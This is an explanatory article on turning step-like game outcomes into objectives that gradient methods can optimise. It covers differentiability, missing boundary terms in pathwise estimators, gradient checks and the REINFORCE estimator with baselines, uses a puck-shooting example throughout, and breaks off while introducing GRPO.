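# Writing rewards that gradient methods can optimise: from game outcomes to differentiable objectives

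## What a gradient method needs from an objective

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act, in a game, a physical simulation or a conversation, by scoring the results of its actions. The program is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes these until the scores improve. Most such training uses a gradient, which describes how a small change to each parameter would affect the score, and takes a small step in the direction that raises it. In *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, Blondel and Roulet (2024) say that methods that only evaluate an objective scale to perhaps ten parameters, while methods that use derivatives scale to millions or billions. Ten is too low for methods that estimate a gradient from samples, which routinely train large networks, but few people dispute that methods using derivatives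 scale better.

The scores people care about seldom have a useful slope. For example, a side wins or loses a game, and a program passes or fails its test. Many techniques exist to make gradient methods work on objectives like these.

### States, actions and returns

The running example is a small shooting game. A player slides a puck along a line towards a goal that runs from −1 to 1. The player picks an aim θ, but the hand wobbles, so the puck stops at x = θ + ε, where ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). About two shots in three stop within 1 of the aim. A shot scores 1 if the puck stops in the goal and 0 otherwise.

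The state is everything the game records at one moment. In the shooting game, it is the puck's position. In chess, it is the position of every piece, whose turn it is, and facts about the past that still matter, such as whether a king may castle. An action is what the player does in a state. The policy is a rule with adjustable parameters that turns a state into an action or into probabilities of actions. The shooter's policy has one parameter, the aim θ, and its action is the push θ + ε, where ε is the wobble.

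After each action, the rules produce a next state and a numerical reward. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) describes this cycle as repeating until a terminal state ends the episode. The trajectory is the record of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on up to s_T, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. Practitioners often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which makes long games easier to optimise but biases the answer somewhat. One shot is an episode of one step, so its return is its reward. The true outcome is the result the designer cares about, computed by the unaltered rules, which here is whether the shot scores a goal.

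### Following a slope

The derivative of a function f at θ is the number that the ratio (f(θ + δ) − f(θ)) / δ approaches as δ shrinks to zero. If the ratio settles on one number, from whichever side δ approaches, f is differentiable at θ. With many parameters there is one such derivative for each, and the list of them is the gradient. Blondel and Roulet show that, for a differentiable function, the gradient is the direction in which the function rises fastest. Gradient ascent repeats one update,

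θ ← θ + η × (gradient at θ),

where η, the step size, is a small positive number. The direction is only good locally. It guarantees an improvement for a small enough step and nothing beyond that.

To get the gradient of a reward with respect to a policy's parameters, one follows the links between them. The parameters determine the action, the action determines the next state, and the state determines the reward. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the sensitivities of the links:

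dr/dθ = (dr/ds) × (ds/da) × (da/dθ).

With the wobble held fixed, moving the shooter's aim by a millimetre moves both the push and the puck by a millimetre. The last two factors are therefore both 1, so the product equals dr/ds.

Longer games have longer chains. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of simulators that compute their own derivatives, set out the general form. Write A_t for the sensitivity of the state after step t to the state before it, and B_t for its sensitivity to the parameters. After three steps the final state's sensitivity to the parameters is

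ds₃/dθ = A₂A₁B₀ + A₂B₁ + B₂.

Each term takes the effect of the parameters on one move and carries it through all the later steps. Software can compute the sum by starting at the reward and working backwards. This takes a small multiple of the simulation's own computation, however many parameters there are, but it needs the states from the forward run. If the reward depends only on the final state, the whole sum is multiplied by dr/ds₃, so the gradient is zero whenever dr/ds₃ is zero, however well-behaved the policy and the physics are.

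### Corners, steps and slopes that mislead

People call an objective "non-differentiable" for quite different reasons, and only some of them are a problem.

Suppose the shooting game penalised players by the distance they miss, so that the reward is 0 inside the goal and −(|x| − 1) outside it. The graph then has a corner at each post, where the derivative doesn't exist. At x = 1, for example, the slope is 0 from the left and −1 from the right. This hardly matters for training, because a puck stops exactly on a post with probability zero, and everywhere outside the goal the derivative exists and points back towards the goal. Neural networks also contain many corners, and differentiation software handles them by using one of the two neighbouring slopes.

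The actual score is a step function, 0 outside the goal and 1 inside, with a jump at each post. It has no derivative at the jumps, but the harm comes from its derivative being zero everywhere else. Blondel and Roulet describe such derivatives as well-defined and uninformative. Jaeger and Geiger likewise note that most loss functions, including steps, are differentiable almost everywhere, and that the main problem with a step is that its gradient gives an optimiser neither a direction nor a magnitude. They then use "non-differentiable" for both steps and functions with corners, which is convenient but easy to misread, since a corner usually needs no remedy.

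A derivative can also exist, be far from zero, and point the wrong way. *DiffTaichi* (2019), which introduced a programming language for differentiable simulators, gives the example of a ball that bounces off frictionless ground without gravity or loss of speed. *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts* (2022) revisits the task with a ball that starts at height 1 and falls at speed 2, in a simulation that lasts one second. The ball hits the ground after half a second and ends at height 1. A ball that starts at 0.9 hits the ground earlier, has longer to climb, and ends at 1.1, so the true derivative of final height with respect to starting height is −1.

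A simple simulator, however, checks for collisions only at the end of each time step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the ball moves 0.02 per step. If the ball starts slightly lower, the simulator still registers the collision at the same step, so the ball reverses at the same time and ends lower by the same amount. The derivative of the program is therefore +1. If the ball starts 0.02 lower, the collision registers one step earlier, and the earlier reversal adds 0.04 to the final height. A plot of final height against starting height is a saw-tooth in which each tooth slopes up but the jumps between teeth make the overall trend slope down. Shrinking the time step makes the teeth smaller but leaves their slope at +1.

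The answer here is the exact derivative of the program that ran, but the wrong derivative for the physics that the program approximates. Shu and colleagues treat this gap, between the derivative an engine computes and the one its user expects, as one of two that recur throughout the literature on differentiable simulation. The other is between having a correct derivative and making progress with it. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the second gap with a ball that should transfer as much angular momentum as possible to a pivoting bar. Following the gradient raises the transferred momentum until the ball misses the bar completely, because the gradient is correct up to that point but carries no information about where the ball will start to miss.

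### Why game outcomes are steps

A quantity that can only be 0 or 1 either stays constant or jumps, so its slope is zero wherever it has one. *The problem with DDPG* (2019), a paper on why one popular training algorithm fails, proves a version of this for deterministic environments with sparse rewards, meaning rewards that are zero in nearly every state. If the reward can take only finitely many values, the derivative of the return with respect to the action is zero wherever it exists.

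Rules lead to the same shape because people write them mostly as "if" statements. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (2023) traces the jumps in a program's output to its branch and loop conditions, which divide the inputs into regions where the output varies continuously. In a game, the output tends to be constant within each region. *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators* (2017) gives the usual form, in which the reward is a fixed amount if h(s) ≥ 0 and zero otherwise, where h is a function of the state s. For the puck, h(x) = 1 − |x|.

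Whether a continuous h exists matters in practice. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect forged images and text, distinguishes scores that apply a threshold to a continuous measurement, such as the overlap between a predicted region and the true one, from scores that are discrete to begin with, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. The puck's distance from the goal is a continuous measurement and part of the state, but the score depends only on whether that distance crosses the threshold.

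The reward in chess is exact, but it can't be differentiated with respect to the board position. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, defines it as 1 for a winning state, −1 for a losing state and 0 for every other, leaving draws aside. A queen earns no reward of its own, because the player cares about it only as a means to winning. Chess positions are discrete, so the derivative dr/ds is undefined. Encoding the board as a list of numbers and letting them vary continuously does not help, since a smooth path from a lost position to a won one would pass through arrangements that the rules don't cover. In a game of forty moves a side that ends in a win or loss, the reward is 0 at every position until the last, where it is 1 or −1.

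Some zero slopes, however, correctly describe the world, and rewriting the rules should not remove them. Shu and colleagues give the example of a ball that drops onto a table and comes to rest at the same spot from any of a range of heights, so its final position does not depend on the height within that range. The shooter's zero slope is different, because a larger change of aim does affect how often the puck goes in.

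### A flat reward and a smooth chance

The shooter's reward is 1 if the stopping point x is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is flat on either side of each jump, the chain rule gives a gradient of 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 for any single shot, whether it scores or misses.

Plotted against the aim θ, the chance of scoring looks nothing like this. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal number falls below z. Then

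P(θ) = Φ(1 − θ) − Φ(−1 − θ).

Blondel and Roulet derive the same kind of expression for the same gate, 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere, by adding noise to its input. Writing φ for the height of the bell curve, the slope is

P′(θ) = φ(1 + θ) − φ(1 − θ).

As the aim moves right, φ(1 + θ) is the rate at which shots enter the goal across the left post, and φ(1 − θ) is the rate at which they leave it across the right post. A small shift moves only a small share of shots across either post, so the chance of scoring changes without jumps.

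| Aim θ | Chance of scoring | Slope of the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.477 | −0.345 |
| 2 | 0.157 | −0.238 |
| 3 | 0.023 | −0.054 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | −0.0001 |

A player who starts with an aim of 2 and uses a step size of 1 moves to 1.76, where the chance of scoring is 0.220, and then to 1.47, where it is 0.311. From an aim of 5, the same procedure does not work in practice, even though the function is still smooth, because only about one shot in 32,000 goes in and the first step moves the aim by about a ten-thousandth.

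The result applies to more than pucks. Suh and colleagues state that the expected cost is differentiable even when the costs or the dynamics are not, provided the actions have Gaussian noise and mild conditions hold on the policy and on how fast costs grow. Similarly, if a chess policy assigns probabilities to moves, and those probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, its probability of winning also varies smoothly, even though the game itself has no randomness.

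However, the player sees only goals and misses, not P(θ), and so has to estimate the slope of P(θ) from samples. Averaging the slopes of individual shots does not work, because each of those slopes is zero.

### What a differentiable reward would buy

Suppose the player maximises −x² instead of the score. With an aim of 2, one puck stops at 2.4 and another at 1.3. The true score is 0 for both, with slope 0. The slopes of −x² are −4.8 and −2.6, so each shot alone gives a direction (aim further left) and a size. With a step size of 0.1, the first shot moves the aim from 2 to 1.52. The benefit is larger for a policy with a million parameters, because a backward pass through a differentiable reward gives a slope for every parameter, while a win or a loss gives only one number per episode.

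However, −x² is a different objective from scoring a goal. It is higher for a shot at 0 than for a shot at 0.9, although both are goals. In this game the best aim is 0 under either objective, because the goal and the noise are symmetric, but Jaeger and Geiger warn that differentiable stand-ins generally lead to solutions that are suboptimal on the intended objective.

A surrogate reward is any quantity, such as −x², that training maximises in place of the true outcome. A relaxation is a surrogate that replaces hard steps in the rules (thresholds, and/or, discrete choices) with smooth functions, and a number called the temperature sets how soft those functions are. For example, an S-shaped curve at each goalpost gives partial credit to a puck that stops at 1.1. Smoothing by noise keeps the rules unchanged and averages the true outcome over random variation in actions or parameters. P(θ) is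 an average of this kind. The puck that stops at 1.1 still gets 0, but the average has a slope because the share of shots that score changes with the aim.

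## Finding where the gradient is lost

Fixing one broken link between the parameters and the reward does not fix the others, so it helps to find the break first. For example, if the shooter had to choose from ten fixed shots, softening the goalposts would still leave no gradient through the choice. The gradient can be lost at the action, at the transition from one state to the next, or at the readout, which is the rule that turns a state into a verdict. Some tasks also have no code to differentiate.

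### Working back from the reward

The quickest way to find where the gradient is lost is to start at the reward and work backwards, checking at each step whether a small change in the input would change the output.

Readouts usually end in a comparison. Blondel and Roulet write "greater than", "less than" and "equal to" using a single step function, so all three have a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Joining comparisons with "and" or "or", or counting them, doesn't change this. Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* that a count of the samples that meet a condition may become differentiable in the limit of infinitely many samples, but is not differentiable for any finite number. For a fixed set of random numbers, a win rate over a thousand games changes only in steps, even though it looks continuous on a training chart.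 Adding more games makes the steps smaller, but the derivative between them is still zero.

The gradient through a transition can be lost at if-then rules. *A Simple Differentiable Programming Language* (2019) shows that if a condition holds at some input, it also holds for all inputs close enough to it, so the derivative of the whole rule there equals the derivative of the branch that ran. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program, therefore follows the branch taken and ignores the other one. This isn't a problem if the two branches give the same value where they meet, but if they don't, the output jumps. Andelfinger and Cai (2026) explain in *Dimensional Peeking for Low-Variance Gradients in Zeroth-Order Discrete Optimization via Simulation* that every run of a simulation may follow a different path through its branches, and that automatic differentiation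 alone can't account for the jumps between paths.

A branch can make the derivative wrong even when the function has no jump. Hückelheim and colleagues describe a program that returns its input x, using a shortcut that returns the constant 0 when x is 0. The program's values are all correct, but at x = 0 the differentiation software computes a slope of 0 instead of 1. Such inputs are more common than they seem, because programmers write shortcuts for cases that come up often.

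The gradient is lost at the action when the policy picks from a list. If the policy always plays the move with the highest score, a small change in the scores leaves the same move on top. If it draws the move at random, the probabilities change smoothly but the move doesn't. He and Wu (2026) prove in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* that, for common discrete random variables, no estimate built from the slope of the reward at the sampled value is correct for every differentiable reward. For example, let z be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let the reward be 3z² − 2z³, which equals 0 at z = 0 and 1 at z = 1. The average reward is p, so its slope with respect to p is 1. But the reward curve is flat at both 0 and 1, so any estimate that multiplies the curve's slope at the sampled value by a weight is zero. The average reward depends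 only on the reward's values at 0 and 1, and a smooth curve through those values can have any slope at either point.

Finally, the reward may come from a black box, such as a person or a closed program. In *Evolutionary Retrofitting*, Videau, Zameshina and colleagues (2024) work with several rewards that gradient methods can't use directly, including kills per life in the video game *Doom*, the accuracy of translated computer code and people's opinions of generated images. They adjust a small part of an already trained model by trial and error, using a few dozen to a few hundred scores. They note that such methods generally don't scale to all the weights of a large network. A black box can still respond smoothly to its input, so not having its code doesn't by itself show that the slope is zero.

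A break can remove only part of the gradient, because parameters can affect the reward by several routes. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) differentiates several simulated societies, including *Sugarscape*. In *Sugarscape*, each agent moves to the visible cell with the most sugar, harvests it, burns some of its store and dies if the store runs out. A slightly higher burn rate reduces the store directly, and automatic differentiation of the original rules captures that effect. It also makes some agents die sooner, which frees cells for others, but the derivative omits this effect because it passes through an if-then rule and a choice of the largest value. The resulting gradient is nonzero but incomplete, so the error is harder to notice than if the gradient were zero.

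### Five objectives and their breaks

In the table, "intact" means a small change passes through the link. Tokens are the word fragments a language model generates one at a time. The overlap score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the area they cover together.

| Objective | Action | Transition | Readout | Code to differentiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | Breaks: one point on the board, or a pass | Breaks: captured stones leave the board | Breaks: sign of score minus compensation | Yes |
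| Winning a real-time strategy game | Mostly breaks: what to build, whom to attack | Breaks: a unit dies when its health reaches zero | Breaks: one side meets the victory condition | Often none |
| Ball crossing a goal line | Intact: direction and force of the kick | Intact in free flight, may break at bounces and posts | Breaks: over the line or not | In a simulator only |
| Program passing its tests | Breaks: sampled tokens | Adds each token to the text, with no smooth change to pass on | Breaks: every test must pass | Seldom usable |
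| Overlap score above a threshold | Intact if a network outputs coordinates, breaks if it writes them as tokens | None, since there is one step | Breaks: above the threshold or not | Yes |

In Go, the gradient is lost at every step between the policy and the reward. White receives compensation points for moving second, and the sign of Black's score minus the sum of White's score and the compensation determines the winner. Removing the sign gives the winning margin, but this is not a differentiable reward either, because stones occupy whole points and so the margin changes in whole points. Even if the margin were continuous, a policy that samples its moves would have no gradient through them.

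In a strategy game, access to the code also matters. The rules contain many continuous quantities, such as health, money and positions. A designer who could edit the code might smooth many of the discontinuous steps, but anyone who has only the finished game has to treat it as a black box.

The ball is the mildest case. When it has a clear path to the goal in a simulator, the gradient is lost only at the readout, as in the shooting game. The readout applies a threshold to the distance from the ball to the line, which is continuous. A program under test has no comparable continuous quantity. Changing one character can stop a working program from running, and a program whose text is nearly correct may behave very differently from a correct one.

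The overlap score shows that the diagnosis also depends on how the gradient is estimated. *OmniVL-Guard* describes a model whose overlap improves from 0.45 to 0.48 without any increase in reward, because the reward is a step function. In the paper's experiments on locating tampered parts of images, the model's average overlap was 51.08% before reinforcement learning. Training with a step reward, with its threshold at 0.6, barely helped, raising the average to 51.29%, while a reward that rises exponentially with the overlap raised it to 54.26%. But the training method weights the probability of each sampled answer by its reward and never differentiates the reward, so the step's zero derivative can't be the direct cause. A more likely explanation is that a step gives the same reward to answers of different quality. If all the sampled answers to a question fall on one side of the threshold,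 there is no difference in reward for the method to use. The evidence is limited to one comparison on one task, with one threshold.

### The step function under noise

Policies and simulators usually involve randomness, so the aim is to raise the average reward. A pathwise estimator differentiates the reward along each sampled trajectory and averages the results. It works well for continuous actions and smooth rewards, but it can fail completely when the reward has a step.

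Suppose the shooter scores whenever the puck stops at or to the right of 0, so the reward is 1 if θ + ε ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The average reward is the probability that ε is at least −θ, which is Φ(θ). Its slope is φ(θ), which is positive for every aim and about 0.40 at θ = 0. But the derivative of the reward for any single shot is 0, so the average of these derivatives is also 0, however many shots are averaged.

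Suh and colleagues use this example and note that the variance of the estimate is also zero, so the estimate is perfect by the common measure of how much it varies between samples. Physicists treat the derivative of a step as an infinitely narrow spike with area 1, and integrating that spike against the bell curve gives φ(θ). Suh and colleagues point out that sampling can't reproduce this integral, because no finite set of shots lands on the spike.

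The original goal, from −1 to 1, behaves the same way. At an aim of 3 the true slope is about −0.054, but the pathwise estimate is exactly 0.

### The missing boundary term

The error lies in swapping two operations. The player wants the derivative of an average but has computed the average of derivatives. For a fixed aim, a shot scores if the wobble ε lies between −1 − θ and 1 − θ, so

P(θ) = ∫ φ(ε) dε, from −1 − θ to 1 − θ.

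The aim θ appears only in the limits of the integral. Differentiating inside the integral gives 0, because φ(ε) does not contain θ. The true slope, φ(1 + θ) − φ(1 − θ), comes entirely from the movement of the limits. This contribution is the boundary term. More generally, if the puck's stopping point moves one for one with the aim,

slope of the average = average of the slopes + sum over jumps of (height of jump × density of shots at the jump).

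A jump's height is positive if the reward rises from left to right and negative if it falls. If there are no jumps, the sum over jumps is zero, so the pathwise estimator is correct for continuous rewards under mild conditions.

The boundary affects the gradient even though a shot lands exactly on a post with probability zero. Lee, Yu and Yang (2018), in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, use a counterexample to reject the argument that this zero probability makes the boundary negligible. In the shooting game, if the player takes 10,000 shots at an aim of 3 and repeats them with the same wobbles at 2.9, about 60 misses become goals. Halving the move roughly halves that number, so the fraction of shots that become goals, divided by the size of the move, settles near 0.054 rather than shrinking to zero. These goals come from shots that land near the post, so no shot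 has to land exactly on it.

When the reward has both slopes and jumps, the pathwise estimate is wrong even where it isn't zero. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) simplifies a counterexample by Lee and colleagues to a reward of −θ²/2, plus 1 if θ + ε ≥ 0. The true slope of the average reward is −θ + φ(θ), but the pathwise estimate is −θ. An optimiser that follows this estimate stops at θ = 0, where the average reward is 0.5 and the true slope is 0.40. The best θ is about 0.37, which gives an average reward of about 0.58.

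The preprint *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable* (Sornwanee, 2026) argues that a 2025 method for choosing whole-number solutions under constraints makes this mistake, swapping the derivative and the average in a loss that jumps whenever a constraint switches on. In its smallest example, a function equals x when a uniform random number between 0 and 1 is at most x, and 0 otherwise. The average is x², with slope 2x, but the averaged sample derivative is only x, so half of the gradient is missing. Sornwanee suggests that the error may explain the method's good results. In a one-variable case where 0 is the only allowed answer, the published loss can have its minimum above 0.5, but the incomplete gradient always pushes towards 0. Sornwanee reports that this guarantee doesn't carry over to two variables.

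Computer graphics researchers have the most experience with restoring the boundary term. A pixel's colour is an average over many light rays, and when an object moves, its outline moves across the pixel, just as the goalposts move across the wobbles in the shooting game. Renderers that compute derivatives can place extra samples on the outlines to estimate the boundary term. *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* (2025) describes another method, which changes variables so that the edges stay still. We can do the same in the shooting game by integrating over stopping points instead of wobbles. The limits are then always −1 and 1, and θ appears only in the smooth density φ(x − θ).

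Some projects instead remove the jumps from the problem. *Real Cameras are Radiometric* (2026), on calibrating cameras with a printed pattern, models the pattern's sharp edges as slightly blurred, 50 micrometres wide, so brightness changes continuously as the camera moves.

These methods only work if we know where the boundaries are. The estimator by Lee and colleagues samples them with modest extra computation, but it only covers programs that have no loops, a fixed number of random variables, and conditions that are linear in those variables. It can handle the two goalposts, but not a strategy game, which applies thousands of interacting rules in a loop.

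### Testing for a lost gradient

Obvious breaks in the gradient can be found by reading the code, but in a large simulator they may be inside a library. The most reliable test is to compare the automatic derivative with a finite difference of the average reward. The finite difference is the average reward over many episodes at θ + h minus the average at θ − h, divided by 2h. Using the same random numbers for both sets of episodes removes much of the noise.

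The step h matters a great deal. The table shows the result to expect for the shooting game at θ = 3, where the true slope is −0.054, from 100,000 shots on each side with shared wobbles.

| Step h | Shots whose result differs | Estimated slope | Typical error from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 15,900 | −0.078 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | about 1,090 | −0.054 | 0.0016 |
| 0.001 | about 11 | −0.054 | 0.016 |
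| 0.000001 | almost always none | 0 in about 99 runs of 100 | not meaningful |

A step of 1 gives a precise estimate of the average slope between aims of 2 and 4, but the slope changes over that range, so the average can differ from the slope at the point being checked. The smallest step is more dangerous. It would suit a derivative check on a smooth function, but here it returns 0, which matches the automatic derivative, so the broken gradient passes the check. Hückelheim and colleagues recommend trying several step sizes to separate rounding error from the error of too large a step. With sampled outcomes, trying several sizes shows whether the estimate holds steady over a range of steps, as it does here between 0.1 and 0.001.

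Another common check runs automatic differentiation both forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output, then compares the results. It finds bugs in the software but not lost gradients because, as Hückelheim and colleagues note, both directions give the same wrong derivative in those cases.

A policy with a million parameters has too many partial derivatives to check one by one. One can instead move all the parameters together along a few random directions and compare the change in average reward with the change predicted from the gradient. This test misses errors at right angles to those directions. If the policy samples discrete moves, using the same random numbers before and after the change reduces noise less, because one different move early in a game can change the rest of the game.

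Counting zero gradients takes less computation than a finite-difference check. One computes the gradient separately for a few hundred episodes and counts how many are exactly zero, not just small. In the shooting game, all of them are. To find the link where the zeros begin, one computes the derivative of the reward with respect to the final state, then the action, then the parameters. Some software raises an error at a break, with a message that the reward does not depend on the parameters, which is more helpful than returning zero without warning. But counting zeros misses cases where only part of the gradient is lost. In the example with −θ²/2 and a step, hardly any sampled derivatives are zero, and only the finite difference reveals the error.

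The third test is a plot. One picks a direction in parameter space, moves along it in small steps and draws two curves, one of the reward with all random numbers fixed and one of the average over many episodes. The common failures look quite different:

| Cause | Automatic derivative | Reward with random numbers fixed | Averaged outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the readout | Exactly 0 | Flat steps | Smooth slope |
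| Jump on some routes only | Plausible, but differs from the finite difference | Sloping pieces with sudden jumps | Smooth, with a different slope |
| Collisions checked once per time step | Steady, possibly with the wrong sign | Saw-tooth | Follows the overall trend if the noise spans several teeth |
| Chaotic motion | Very large and erratic | Jagged at every scale | Often smooth |
| Success too rare | Exactly 0 | Flat, with steps far away | Flat within sampling error |
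| Outcome does not depend on the parameter | Exactly 0 | Flat | Flat |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. At an aim of 5, goals are so rare that a modest test produces none, and aiming appears to make no difference. Plotting a wider range of aims separates the two cases, because the curve rises once the aim comes within reach of the goal.

Finite differences can also be wrong. Hückelheim and colleagues give the example of a cosine wave averaged over a long but finite time. The average tends to zero whatever the wave's frequency, but its true derivative with respect to the frequency keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. Finite differences miss these oscillations and converge to 0, which is the wrong derivative for any finite time, though probably the one the user wanted. So if the two methods disagree, something is wrong with the objective or its gradient, and the plot usually shows which.

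## Keeping the true outcome and estimating its gradient from samples

A finite difference estimates the slope of the average reward without differentiating the game's rules. But it handles one parameter at a time, so a network with a million parameters would need two million batches of games for a single step. The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, gets the slope for every parameter from one batch. It uses the true outcome of each game without differentiating it.

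### Deriving the estimator

The derivation starts from the average over the puck's stopping points x, which the previous section used to keep the goalposts still:

P(θ) = ∫ r(x) φ(x − θ) dx,

where r(x) is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. The rules give a puck at 0.8 the same reward wherever the player was aiming, so r(x) does not depend on θ. Only the smooth density φ does, so we can take the derivative inside the integral:

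P′(θ) = ∫ r(x) × (d/dθ) φ(x − θ) dx.

This is correct, but it isn't an average over shots, so a player can't estimate it by shooting. To turn it into one, we use the fact that the derivative of log φ equals the derivative of φ divided by φ. Substituting gives

P′(θ) = ∫ r(x) × [(d/dθ) log φ(x − θ)] × φ(x − θ) dx.

The density is a weight again, so the slope is the average, over shots from the current aim, of the reward times the quantity in square brackets. Statisticians call that quantity the score, a term unrelated to goals scored. For the bell curve it equals x − θ, which is the wobble ε, so each shot's estimate of the slope is r × ε.

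Suppose the player aims at 2. A puck that stops at 0.8 is a goal with a wobble of −1.2, so its slope estimate is −1.2, which would move the aim left. Pucks that stop at 2.4 and 1.3 miss and contribute 0. The average over 1,000 shots typically differs from the true slope of −0.238 by about 0.02. With a step size of 1, this average moves the aim to about 1.76, as the exact slope did.

Jaeger and Geiger explain that the reward does not depend on the policy, so it acts as a constant factor in the derivative. The trainer needs only the reward's value, which can come from a threshold, a person or a closed program. The policy must choose its actions at random, and the logarithm of their probabilities must be differentiable in the policy's parameters.

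The range of possible actions must also stay fixed. If the wobble were uniform between −1 and 1, every reachable stopping point would have the same density, so the score would be 0 for every shot. The estimate would always be 0 even though the chance of scoring changes with the aim, because that change would come entirely from the moving edges of the density.

The score-function estimator also works for discrete choices. In the previous section's example, z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the reward equals z. The score at z = 1 is the derivative of log p, which is 1/p. The estimate is the reward times the score, so it is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true slope of 1. Estimates built from the slope of a smooth reward curve gave 0 in the same example.

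Sampling is unnecessary if the trainer knows the reward of every possible action. Jaeger and Geiger use the example of image classification, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for any other. The trainer can compute the expected reward exactly by summing over all the labels, and following its gradient raises the probability of the right one. Replacing that probability with its negative logarithm gives the standard loss for training classifiers.

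### Subtracting a baseline

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave this family of methods its name and its main theorem. The update for each parameter is

change in θ = α × (r − b) × score,

where α is the step size and b, the baseline, is a number that doesn't depend on the action just taken. Williams proved that the average update is α times the gradient of the expected reward, whatever the baseline. The reason is that the score averages to zero. Probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some of them lowers others, and the average of b × score is b × 0.

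Subtracting a baseline from the rewards can greatly reduce the noise. Suppose the game awarded 101 points for a goal and 100 for a miss. The slope would be the same as before, but each shot's estimate would be about 100 times its wobble. At an aim of 3, the player would have to average about 3.5 million shots to bring the typical error down to the size of the slope. Subtracting 100 from every reward reduces this to 44 shots.

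The usual baseline is the average reward, which is a reasonable choice but can increase the variance. In the shooting game, it halves the variance of a single estimate at an aim of 1 but reduces it by only 4% at an aim of 3, where the average reward is already close to 0. At an aim of 0, it doubles the variance. Shots with small wobbles score there and shots with large wobbles miss, so giving misses a reward of 0 keeps the estimates small. Subtracting the average of 0.68 gives misses a reward of −0.68, and their large wobbles then produce large estimates. Williams wrote that the theorem offered no basis for comparing baselines, though researchers generally believed that comparing rewards with a running average improved performance.

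### The price of rare success

The table covers the plain estimator, with no baseline. The last two columns show how many shots the player needs before the standard error (the typical error of the average) falls to the size of the slope and to a tenth of it.

| Aim θ | Chance of scoring | Slope | Standard deviation of one estimate | Shots for error equal to slope | Shots for a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
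| 1 | 0.477 | −0.345 | 0.50 | 2 | 210 |
| 2 | 0.157 | −0.238 | 0.57 | 6 | 580 |
| 3 | 0.023 | −0.054 | 0.36 | 44 | 4,400 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | −0.0044 | 0.12 | 745 | 74,500 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | −0.00013 | 0.024 | 31,700 | 3.2 million |

Beyond an aim of 2, the standard deviation falls as the aim moves further from the goal, but the slope falls faster. When goals are rare, the number of shots needed to reduce the error to the size of the slope is close to one divided by the chance of scoring. At an aim of 5, the player needs about 31,600 shots on average to get any information.

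From an aim of 3, every goal has a wobble between −4 and −2, so every goal moves the aim in the right direction. But about 36% of batches of 44 shots contain no goal, and these leave the aim unchanged. A player who takes few shots per batch therefore leaves the aim unchanged much of the time, then moves it too far after a batch with a goal.

Misses also carry information, but very little. Because the wobbles average to zero, the average wobble for misses must have the opposite sign to the average for goals. At an aim of 3, the average is −2.37 for goals and +0.055 for misses. Moving away from misses would in principle take the player towards the goal, but an average of 0.055 is hard to detect when individual wobbles have a standard deviation of 1.

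### Games with many decisions

The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the rules' probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain θ, so the terms for the rules disappear when we differentiate, and the estimate for one game is

(R − b) × sum over t of (d/dθ) log π(a_t | s_t),

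where R is the return and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy chose action a_t in state s_t. The trainer doesn't need to know the rules, let alone differentiate them. Williams gave this form for episodes with one reward at the end.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a more general result, which researchers call the policy gradient theorem:

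gradient = sum over states s of d(s) × sum over actions a of (d/dθ) π(a | s) × Q(s, a).

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a there. The formula has no term with the derivative of d(s), even though changing the policy also changes which states it visits. An action therefore needs credit only for the rewards that come after it. The baseline may also vary from state to state. Sutton and colleagues point out that this leaves the average of the gradient estimate unchanged but can affect its variance substantially.

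The noise grows with the number of actions. Given everything that happened earlier in the game, each action's score averages to zero, so the scores are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the variances are similar, the standard deviation of the summed scores grows with the square root of the number of actions. The final win or loss multiplies the whole sum, so actions that decided the game get the same reward as actions that made no difference.

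For example, suppose a player takes 100 shots with an aim of 1, where the slope is −0.345, and learns only what share of them scored. Multiplying that share by the sum of all 100 wobbles gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 4.8. Subtracting the average share first, as a baseline, reduces this to about 0.6, which is still no more precise than an estimate from a single shot. If the player could see each shot's result and pair it with its own wobble, the standard deviation would be 0.05.

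In 1999, Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with a learned value function (here called a critic) and had attracted relatively little attention. They wrote that it seemed to need a critic to learn quickly. REINFORCE has since become central to training language models, and one popular version uses repeated attempts at the same problem instead of a critic.

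### Training language models on pass or fail

A language model's answer to a maths problem may run to thousands of tokens, each of them a decision, and an automatic checker returns 1 or 0 at the end. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its developers introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, samples a group of G answers to the same problem, or prompt. It gives answer i the weight

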